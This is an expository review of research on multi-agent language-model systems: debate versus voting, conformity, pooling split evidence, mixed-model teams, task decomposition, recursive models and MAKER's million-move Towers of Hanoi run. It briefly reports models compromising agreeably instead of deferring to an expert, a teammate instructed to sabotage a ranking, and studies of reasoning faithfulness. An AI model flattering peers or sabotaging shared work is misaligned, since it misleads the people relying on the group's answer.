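In a debate, several agents answer a question and then revise their answers after reading each other's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of collecting several answers from the effect of revising them by taking a vote before any agent had read another's answer. They used five agents, seven benchmarks and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged their results over the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run scored 0.670, two rounds of debate 0.715, and the five-way vote 0.747. Debate did better than a single run but worse than a vote on the agents' initial answers.

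Debate beat the vote in six combinations, tied in one and lost in seven. Arithmetic accounts for about two-thirds of the vote's total lead, mainly because Qwen scored 99% with the vote and 76% after debate. Without arithmetic, debate was only about one point behind on average. Du and colleagues had seen a large gain from debate on a similar arithmetic task, with an older model and three agents, so debate does not always produce that gain. Longer debates did no better. Qwen's average fell from 0.738 after two rounds to 0.705 after five, and Llama's fell from 0.693 to 0.676.

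Choi and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included. Let p be the share of its weight on the correct answer, S its total weight and N the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads are also right with average probability p, it can expect Np correct answers, and the expected new share is

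(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p.

Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so p, the share of weight on the right answer, is 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are right. Adding the answers to each agent's weights brings them to 6 and 4, and the share is still 0.6. If all five answers are right, the share rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. Belief in the right answer can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

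The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. Under that assumption, agents are no more likely to adopt a correct answer than an equally popular wrong one, so it is not surprising that debate doesn't improve accuracy on average. Accuracy would rise if good arguments persuaded agents more often than bad ones. The experiments are therefore the important evidence, and in them the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round.

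The vote can still get worse while individual accuracy stays flat. Before a debate, the agents' chance errors on a question are independent, so a vote can cancel some of them. After reading the same messages, the agents tend to make the same errors, and if they have persuaded each other of one answer, their vote is little better than a single agent's answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested five copies of Llama 3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and found that they were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions after debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness after a debate than before one. The content of the messages seemed to matter little in this test, since replacing them with messages about unrelated questions lowered accuracy only from 56.7% to 55.0%.

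Choi and colleagues also tried to bias debate towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to fix each agent's answer once it was correct, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 0.83. This shows how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon correct answers, but nobody has the answer key in practice. They also tested two rules that use the majority answer in place of the key. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, and under the other, it copies the majority 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither averaged more than 0.763, just below the 0.769 that Qwen got from a vote with no debate.

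### The conformity threshold

*PACE* contains another simple model, which shows when a round of discussion lowers accuracy. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent turns right during the round, and b the chance that a right agent turns wrong. If a share p of the agents are right beforehand, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb.

The change is negative whenever p is above the conformity threshold,

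p* = a / (a + b).

Debate can lower a group's accuracy even when wrong agents are twice as likely to change their minds as right ones, as with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.67. A group that starts at 0.75 gains 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and loses 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so it falls to 0.725. After another round it is at about 0.71, and it continues to fall towards 0.67. A group that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.55 and approaches the same level from below. The better group gets worse because it has three times as many right agents as wrong ones, so more agents lose a correct answer than gain one.

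The medical exam gives rough real values for the formula when it is applied to the majority's verdict on the 65 divided questions. Discussion corrected 10 of 19 wrong verdicts, so a is about 0.53, and made 2 of 46 right verdicts wrong, so b is about 0.04. The threshold is then 0.92. The majority was right on 71% of these questions at first, well below the threshold, and the council finished at 83%. It also helped that the council discussed only questions on which its members differed, because unanimous first answers were already right about 97% of the time and left little to gain.

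Reliably checking proposed changes would raise the threshold. In the example above, if a program blocked nine out of ten harmful changes and let all the good ones through, b would fall to 0.01 and the threshold would rise to 0.95. But a vote or a single model could use the same program, so a fair comparison has to give it to them as well.

The formula treats a and b as constants, but the influence on an agent usually depends on how many others disagree with it. The formula works best for describing a discussion that someone has already measured. Using it to predict a different group's results would require assuming that the group has the same rates.

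### When members hold different evidence

The proof in *PACE* implies that communication can add information about the answer only if the members hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the example of three fair coin flips, recorded as bits. Each agent sees one bit, and the task is to compute the XOR of all three, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows only its own bit has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Learning a second bit from another agent doesn't improve its chance, because the third bit is equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1. Once it learns the third bit, it can compute the answer with certainty.

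Voting is useless here because each agent is guessing. One complete exchange of messages solves the problem if the agents state all the evidence, pass it on and interpret it correctly, but a partial exchange doesn't help.

Language models are bad at pooling facts that are split among them. Psychologists devised the hidden profile task to study human groups. In this task, the facts that everyone shares favour the wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a version with four candidates and five agents, all copies of Llama 3.1-8B. Each agent saw four shared criteria that favoured a decoy, and two of six private criteria that favoured the right candidate.

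| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Guessing among four candidates | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% |
| Vote over five calls with split evidence | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 calls with split evidence | 1.0% |

Debate did much better than voting, even when the vote used almost as many tokens. But it was worse than guessing, and worse than a debate in which the messages had nothing to do with the question. The transcripts show why. An agent's first answer was the decoy in 79% of cases. If all four peers also named the decoy, the agent abandoned it only 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. All five agents also mentioned all of their private criteria on only 6% of the questions.

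A single call with all the evidence did so well that splitting the evidence among agents here only created a problem for them to solve through discussion. This suggests giving one model everything whenever possible. The gap was even wider for DeepSeek-R1 14B, a stronger reasoning model, which answered all 50 questions correctly with the full evidence and none when the agents had to pool it. Both models are small, however, and a frontier model might share its evidence better.

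### Expertise in the group

Members may also differ in ability. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let teams of four models talk freely for four rounds and then vote. In one task, borrowed from research on human groups, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One member received expert information about every item. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's own when the other members did not know who had this information, and 82% larger when the researchers told them. According to studies Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is.

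The transcripts suggest that the other members compromised when they should have deferred to the expert. In one, the expert explained why a portable heating unit was not very useful and refused to move it up the list, and another member proposed a position in between. On two of the three tasks from psychology, compromise was associated with significantly worse results and deference with better ones. Larger teams did worse relative to the expert. Compromise also had a benefit, since a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

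Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages this behaviour. Du and colleagues had noticed the same agreeableness in their debates three years earlier and suggested a similar cause. Neither group tested the idea, which would require comparing these models with ones that had not had such training.

Telling the team who knew what did help in another task, where each of the four members held hidden facts about a different election candidate. It reduced the team's excess error from 66% to 17%, though the margins of error were wide.

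Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, with members ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on samples of 100 questions from five benchmarks. They report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their "expert", defined as whichever member did best on each question. This standard is much harder to match than the overall score of the best single model.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
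|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 61.0 |
| Team discussion | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Best single member | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Discussion, team told the expert for each question | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| At least one member right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

Ordinary discussion scored one or two points below the best single member on four benchmarks, a difference well within chance for 100 questions, and clearly below it only on MATH-500. Discussion beat the majority vote on all five benchmarks, by 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Choi and colleagues found that majority voting did better on average, but their agents were copies of one model. When members differ in ability, several weak ones can outvote a strong one, and discussion gives the strong one a chance to change their answers.

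Teams of models that were told which member was the expert on each question beat their best single member on four benchmarks. Users could not do this in practice, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify the expert. The result does show that the members had complementary knowledge, and that the teams used some of it when the expert was identified.

### Different models, different mistakes

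Copies of one model tend to favour the same wrong answers. Mixing different models is the natural remedy, but it usually means adding weaker ones. Suppose three models vote on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If one is right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 74% of the time, so it would be better to ask the best model alone. The two weaker models would each have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the vote to beat the best model, and they would need to be more accurate still if the models shared some of their errors.

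To test whether diversity helps, researchers should compare a mixed council with a council of the same design that uses only the mixed council's best model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) examines this question and calls its single-model alternative Self-MoA. Wang and colleagues' comparison with a single GPT-4o answer doesn't settle the question, and neither does any other test that changes the number of calls and the mix of models at the same time.

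Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that adding Qwen2.5-7B to a group of Llama 3.1-8B agents lowered the correlation between members' correctness by 0.175 on 250 questions, but raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 percentage points. As with repeated samples, a lower correlation helps a vote only if it changes which answer is most common.

In the table of team results, another member had the right answer to between a fifth and a half of the questions that the best model missed, depending on the benchmark. These figures overstate what diversity adds, because some of those answers were probably lucky guesses and the best model might have found others itself on a second attempt. They still show that different models often fail on different questions, and that the difficulty is recognizing which model is right.

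Giving copies of one model different personas is a simpler way to make a group look diverse, though a persona changes how the model approaches a question without giving it new training. Choi and colleagues tried this with Qwen. On professional medicine questions, two rounds of debate among personas such as a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2%, slightly above the vote's 82.4%. On grade-school mathematics, with a lawyer and an economist in the group, debate scored 80.3% and the vote scored 93.7%.

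The case for mixed groups is stronger when they judge subjective work. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) had 20 models respond to interpersonal conflicts and rank one another's responses. The combined ranking was closer to human evaluations than any single judge's ranking. Questions like these have no answer key, and each judge has its own biases. A large panel can average out the biases its members don't share.

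## Splitting a task into parts

In a vote or a council, every model works on the whole question. A divided pipeline instead turns a task x into different, usually smaller subtasks q₁, …, qₙ, gets an answer aᵢ to each from a separate call, and merges the answers into a result y:

qᵢ = Sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)  and  y = M(x, a₁, …, aₙ).

The rule S writes each subtask and may use earlier answers to do so. The rule M merges the answers. Either rule can be a program or a model call. In plain redundancy, every qᵢ is x. A model that reasons step by step within one answer isn't dividing the task in this sense, because every step has access to the whole problem and all the earlier working.

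### Forms of division

In a fixed chain, a programmer chooses the steps beforehand. For example, a chain that turns a meeting transcript into minutes could use one call to list the decisions, a second to find who is responsible for each, and a third to write the minutes.

A question can be split into a tree of subquestions. To find out whether the Danube or the Nile flows through more countries, one call counts the countries for the Danube, another counts them for the Nile, and a final call compares the counts. The two counting calls don't need each other's answers, so they can run at the same time, and each could split its question further.

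Split-and-merge often suits long texts. For example, a program cuts 5,000 customer complaints into batches of 50, a model call sorts each batch by subject, and the program adds up the counts. Every call gets the same instruction but different complaints.

A planner with workers leaves the choice of subtasks to a model, as in the earlier example of the annual report.

A model can also call itself. As *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines it, the model writes a subproblem between two special markers. A program then pauses the model, gives a fresh copy only the subproblem, and adds the copy's answer, but not its reasoning, to the original text. The copy can make calls of its own. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the unfinished texts as a stack of frames, and the model reads only the active frame. The context can therefore stay small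 even when the total amount of reasoning is very large.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition, an idea Ought presented in 2018, requires splitting a task into small subtasks that a worker can answer without knowing anything about the rest of the job. Ought calls a program that splits a task this way a recipe. The approach was of interest partly because it could help with supervision. If people can understand and check each step, they can train a system on how it reasons, not only on whether its final result looks right.

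Splitting a task is hard because a worker who sees only one part can't tell what matters to the others. Someone who reads only a company's note on leases will not report a large lease as a kind of debt unless the subtask asks for it. Whoever writes the subtasks has to foresee such connections or allow follow-up questions.

EleutherAI, an open research group, tried splitting up arithmetic tasks with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. In one experiment, the model evaluated nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) * 8) * 9, either giving only the answer or writing out each step from the innermost bracket. It wrote all the steps in one output, so the task was not yet split into parts. In another experiment, each function was a sum of several copies of a simpler function, so the work grew exponentially with depth. This task was split into separate steps that listed the values the model needed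 and then combined them.

| Depth | Nested, answer only (%) | Nested, steps written out (%) | Branched, answer only (%) | Branched, separate steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on nested expressions. When EleutherAI padded the answer-only prompt with blanks to match the length of the worked version, accuracy fell slightly. The low scores on the branched task may be partly due to a faulty prompt. One of its published worked examples gives f(5) as 5, but the calculation that follows uses the correct value, 44, which would teach a model to ignore the results it receives.

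On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored 22.5% with two steps and 20.8% with one. Guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI suggests that the steps were still too hard, because many required the model to recognize an unstated relation such as distance = speed × time.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether using subquestions makes a model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Their paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of using subquestions. For example, the question of whether The Shins formed before Paramore can be split into subquestions about when each band formed. In one version, the model wrote and answered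 the subquestions in a single output. In the other, a fresh call answered each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a final call received the original question and all the subanswers.

"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. One test of faithfulness inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. Another added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt and measured how much accuracy fell.

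| Method | Accuracy (%) | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake (%) | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7 | – | 16.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one output | 86.0 | 9.6 | 21.3 |
| Subquestions, one output | 85.6 | 28.7 | 29.1 |
| Subquestions, separate calls | 81.8 | 33.6 | 9.2 |

Writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy, but answering them in separate calls reduced it by about four points, which left this method only two points ahead of giving no reasoning. One likely cause of the drop is that some subquestions made no sense on their own. The model sometimes repeated such a question instead of rewriting it, and again got no useful answer.

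The gains on the two faithfulness tests came from different features. Most of the extra sensitivity to mistakes came from the question-and-answer format, since it was already present when the model wrote everything in a single output. The protection against wrong suggestions came from answering subquestions in separate calls, which did not include the suggestion. Neither test measures the model's reasoning directly, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge. In a third test, which used worked examples whose correct answer was always "A", the three reasoning methods did about equally well.

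### Recursive Language Models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had a model call itself to process texts that may be too long for its context window. Their program stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing parts of it. The model writes code to search or split the text, and the code can call a model on any piece. The program runs the code, returns a shortened version of the output to the model, and prompts it for more code until the model produces a final answer.

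Because the model calls come from code, a short loop can launch thousands of them, whereas a planner that writes out each subtask in words can delegate only as many as fit in its output.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls on pieces of the input. Questions in the OOLONG benchmark require classifying nearly every entry in a long list, and those in OOLONG-Pairs require comparing nearly all pairs of entries. BrowseComp-Plus questions require finding facts scattered across a few of 1,000 documents.

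| Score (%) | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text (tokens) | 131,000 | 32,000 | 6–11 million |
| Whole text in the prompt | 44.0 | 0.1 | Too long |
| Code only | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Code and calls on pieces | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| Up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the model scored 88% using code without further model calls, so nearly all of the improvement came from letting it search a text it could not read whole. Splitting the task mattered more on OOLONG, where model calls on pieces of the text added 20 points. Code can count entries but can't classify them by meaning, so without those calls the model had to rely on keywords. However, OOLONG has only 50 tasks, so 20 points is a difference of ten tasks.

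Adding levels of calls lowered some models' scores. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the OOLONG score fell from 48% with one level to 26% with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's frequent coding mistakes, which the calls further down can repeat. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, also found that a second level lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The extra calls could also add time, in one case increasing the running time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

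### A million moves without an error

MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin, divides tasks much further. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) cites earlier tests in which the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 had to solve the whole puzzle alone and failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

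In MAKER, each model call produces a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, but no other history. The call returns the next move and the resulting position, which then go into the next prompt. The system therefore splits the task into moves, and it also repeats each one: several calls attempt the same move without exchanging messages, and a vote decides between their answers.

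The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no separate reasoning before it answers. It made an error on roughly one move in 1,000. If each move fails independently with probability δ, the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 − δ)^s ≈ e^(−sδ).

If the model makes an error on one move in 1,000, its chance of completing about a million moves without an error is practically zero. An error rate of one in a million gives only a 35% chance. A 95% chance requires about one error in 20 million moves, so the vote has to make errors about 20,000 times rarer.

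MAKER keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same answer. Any sequence of votes that ends in victory for the right answer has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends in victory for the wrong answer, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as large. The right answer therefore wins with probability

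1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k].

For p = 0.999, this gives the following results.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a move is wrong | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three votes, which required at least three million calls, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. Each additional vote of lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times rarer. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, and a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves.

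### Why larger pieces cost more

Suppose instead that one call makes m moves and the vote compares whole outputs. An output is right only if every move in it is right, which has probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues assume that only one wrong output competes with it in the vote, the one where only the last move is wrong, which has probability p^(m−1)(1 − p). These two outputs make up a share p^(m−1) of all samples and the rest are wasted, so one useful vote takes 1/p^(m−1) samples on average.

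Each useful vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a decision takes about k/(2p − 1) useful votes. If one move costs c, a sample of m moves costs cm, and there are s/m pieces to decide. The two factors of m cancel, and the total cost is about

csk / [p^(m−1)(2p − 1)].

The cost grows exponentially with m because long outputs rarely agree, but at an error rate of one in 1,000 the growth starts slowly. Pieces of 10 moves would cost only 1% more than single moves, pieces of 100 about 10% more, pieces of 1,000 about 2.7 times as much, and pieces of 10,000 about 22,000 times as much. The formula is a strong reason not to ask for thousands of moves at once, but it gives little reason to prefer one move to ten.

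The formula treats p as constant, so it makes larger pieces look more reliable than they are if models make more errors as their output gets longer. Single-move prompts avoid that problem. In tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

### Discarding suspect answers

MAKER also discards outputs that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before the vote. The error rate jumped to around 10% for outputs past about 700 tokens, often because the model had made an early mistake and then kept repeating conflicting arguments.

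Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they were dangerous because they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors had been independent, at most one or two moves should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. Many more did when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number.

One move still took 18 votes. In the published samples for it, two wrong answers moved disk 13 onto disk 14, apparently because the model had mistaken the bottom of a stack for the top. The resulting position was written differently in each, so they counted as separate candidates and split the votes for the wrong move. The right answer won, but if the model had favoured one wrong answer on even one of the million or so moves, the run would probably have failed.

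### What MAKER was given

Every prompt contained a complete method for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that involves another disk. Following this method requires reading the position correctly but no planning, and a short computer program could do it perfectly.

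The researchers also limited each call to one move and decided what information it should receive and how it should report the new position. Their program rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, but it did not check whether the move was legal. Because they knew the correct move at every point, they could measure error rates on a sample of moves and use those rates to choose the model and the lead.

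The researchers made these choices to test the execution of a plan separately from the insight needed to find one. Cognizant calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan". The models could probably have found the plan themselves, since it was the strategy they proposed most often when the researchers gave them none. But in the million-move run, no model had to choose the plan or work out that the puzzle should be split into single moves, which affects how much credit the model deserves.

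### What makes a task divisible

The Towers of Hanoi suits this treatment because little has to pass from one call to the next. Each call needs only the position of the 20 disks and the last move, even after hundreds of thousands of moves. Revising a novel is harder to split up because a change to a character's motives in the second chapter can affect any later page, and a summary short enough to be useful may leave out a detail that a later call needs. Anchan and Sen call such losses a "handoff tax".

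A large task can be split into parts that exchange little information. OOLONG-Pairs, for example, requires a huge number of comparisons, but each involves only two entries, so a program can distribute them among model calls and collect the results.

It also helps if the parts can be checked. In a long chain, one wrong part can spoil everything after it, so the pipeline has to catch errors close to where they occur. A program can check a puzzle move or run a piece of code. MAKER used a vote in place of a full check, which worked because two calls that chose the same move wrote exactly the same thing. Two good plans for a research project would not match word for word, and Meyerson and colleagues name inexact matches as an obstacle to extending their method from execution to insight.

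Finally, someone has to work out where to divide the task. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems made of interdependent subproblems. They compared a single call to the model, a recursive system, and the same system with hints on how to divide the problems.

| Solved (%) | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
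|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive system | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive system with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The recursive system could run code, which may explain much of its success in chess and logic. In mathematics and computer science, it did far worse than a single call until somebody gave it the hints about where to divide the problems. With the hints, the same model could solve many more of them using the same tools.

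Models can sometimes work out how to split a task themselves. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini multiply large numbers by repeatedly splitting each problem into two simpler ones and proposing a rule for combining the results. Other calls to the model voted on both the proposed splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication is a favourable case, since textbooks have taught ways to split it for centuries and the model was almost certainly trained on many of them.

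## When splitting a task pays

Splitting a task gives each call less to read, but a later call sees only what the earlier ones pass on. If a model used every part of its context equally well, the shorter reading would not help and the missing information could only hurt. Tran and Kiela (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

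### The argument from information theory

Let Y be the correct answer to a question. Let C be everything in a single agent's context, including its own working, and let M be the messages that calls in a divided system send one another. If those calls write M from C and nothing else, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

I(Y; C), the mutual information between the answer Y and the context C, measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Summarizing C can lose some of that information but can't add any.

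Tran and Kiela also compare the lowest achievable error rates, because having less information doesn't always mean making more mistakes. Whatever method is used to predict the answer from the messages, an agent with the full context could write the same messages to itself and use that method, and it would be right exactly as often. The best prediction from the context C is therefore at least as good as the best prediction from the messages M.

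Like the proof in *PACE* about discussions, this proof assumes that no outside evidence is added and that the reader makes the best possible use of the text. A worker that runs a search breaks the first assumption if it learns something the single agent doesn't know. The second assumption, which Tran and Kiela call perfect context utilization, fails whenever C contains the answer but the model doesn't find it.

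### Tests with equal thinking budgets

A divided system may also do better only because it uses more tokens for reasoning. Tran and Kiela therefore gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens, from 100 to 10,000 per question. They used two benchmarks of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one divided system, a planner split the question into ordered steps, and the worker on each step read the results of the earlier ones. In another, workers answered independent subtasks at the same time.

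| Average accuracy (%) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Steps in sequence | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks in parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |

Splitting the task helped at a limit of 100 thinking tokens, but that left almost no room for useful reasoning in any system. At 1,000 tokens, the single call beat both systems that split the task, for every combination of model and benchmark. The single call often used fewer tokens than the limit allowed. With Qwen on the FRAMES benchmark and a limit of 10,000, it averaged about 1,300 tokens and scored 26.3%, while the parallel subtasks used about 3,000 and scored 24.4%.

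Three other systems gave the whole question to every worker, and at 10,000 tokens their average scores were within a point of the single call's. One of them, debate, beat the single call 45.8% to 42.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the MuSiQue benchmark. This is an exception to Tran and Kiela's general conclusion that one agent matches or beats several, but it isn't evidence for splitting a task, because each worker in the debate had the whole question.

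Some of the divided system's failures occurred when it combined the workers' results. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, both as a single call and with sequential steps. Only the single call was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential steps were right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the workers' thinking but not in the final answer. But the workers also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single call did, which helps explain the 72 questions that only they got right.

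The published prompts contain the question but no supporting documents, so the models apparently answered from memory. The single call's context was already very short, so splitting the task could not shorten it much. These results are good evidence against splitting short questions, but they don't test the premise about long contexts.

### Damaging the context

Tran and Kiela tested what happens when that premise fails. If a single agent effectively works from a degraded version of C, the messages in a divided system may preserve information that the agent has lost, because they still come from C itself. The data processing inequality then no longer determines which system has more information.

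To imitate this, they damaged the text in four ways and compared a single Qwen call with the sequential system on MuSiQue. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single call led 24.3% to 21.7%. At 50% its lead was under one point, and at 70% it trailed 20.0% to 22.5%. Replacing 70% of the tokens with a mask symbol also put the sequential system ahead, but only by about one point. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single call still led at the highest level of damage.

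So the order can reverse, but it took severe damage and the differences were small. The paper is also unclear about what was damaged. The main text describes corrupting the context before the model starts work, while the appendix describes corrupting the model's own thinking just before it answers. If the appendix is right, the experiment tested how well the model answers from corrupted thinking. That would fit one result, in which the single call scored exactly the same with 70% of the tokens replaced as it had with a budget of 100 thinking tokens. Neither procedure tests how well a model handles a long, undamaged text.

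### What a long context does to accuracy

Anchan and Sen review more direct evidence on long contexts. Hong and colleagues found that the performance of 18 commercial and open models declined as inputs grew, though unevenly across models and tasks. Modarressi and colleagues found that 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens as with short texts, while GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. According to Yufeng Du and colleagues, accuracy can fall even when the model has found the relevant passage. All these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may handle much longer texts.

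The decline also depends on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The share of wrong numbers stayed around 5% at every length. But the prompt also asked, at the top, for a final line in a particular format, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5% (51 responses). The number was still correct in 47 of those 51. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix much of this without splitting the task, though Anchan and Sen did not try it.

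### Attention tax and handoff tax

Anchan and Sen's model weighs the errors that come from long contexts against those that come from handoffs. A task is a chain of L steps, and every step has to succeed. If a step fails with probability ε when the context load is c tokens, its log-loss is

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)).

For small error rates, the log-loss is close to the error rate, so a 1% chance of failure gives a log-loss of about 0.01. If the steps fail independently, their log-losses add up, and the chance of completing the task is e raised to minus the total.

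A single agent starts with a task description of c₀ tokens and accumulates k more at each step, so its load at step t is c₀ + kt. The simplest alternative is to give each step to a fresh agent. After the first step, each agent reads the description, a note of s tokens from the previous agent and the k tokens of its own step. The attention tax is the single agent's extra log-loss at a given step due to its longer context. The handoff tax, h, is the extra log-loss from having a note instead of the full history, with the effect of length removed.

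Suppose log-loss rises in a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc. At step t the single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh agent would, so the attention tax is λ[k(t − 1) − s]. Adding this up from step 2 to step L, and subtracting L − 1 handoffs, gives the advantage of division:

D(L) = (L − 1)(½λkL − λs − h).

This is positive when L is greater than 2(h + λs)/(λk). The crossover depth L* is the smallest whole number above that value, with a minimum of 2.

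In Anchan and Sen's running example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. The description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a note takes 300. They assume a log-loss of 0.002 plus 0.000005 per token, and each handoff adds 0.02. A single agent's error rate is then about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. The formula puts the break-even point at 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5 transactions, so splitting the task is more reliable from 22 transactions on.

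If accuracy doesn't depend on length, λ is zero and D(L) is negative whenever a handoff carries any penalty. One agent should then do the whole task, however long it is. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion under their own premise.

### How many steps each agent should take

A fresh agent for every transaction is rarely the best arrangement, because it means paying the handoff tax as often as possible. If each agent takes m steps, the handoff costs h/m per step on a long task. The context that builds up within an agent's share adds about λkm/2 per step. The sum of the two is smallest where they are equal, which gives

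m* = √(2h / (λk)).

For the ledger, this is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5 transactions. Putting the example's numbers into the model shows how much the choice matters for a ledger of 100 transactions.

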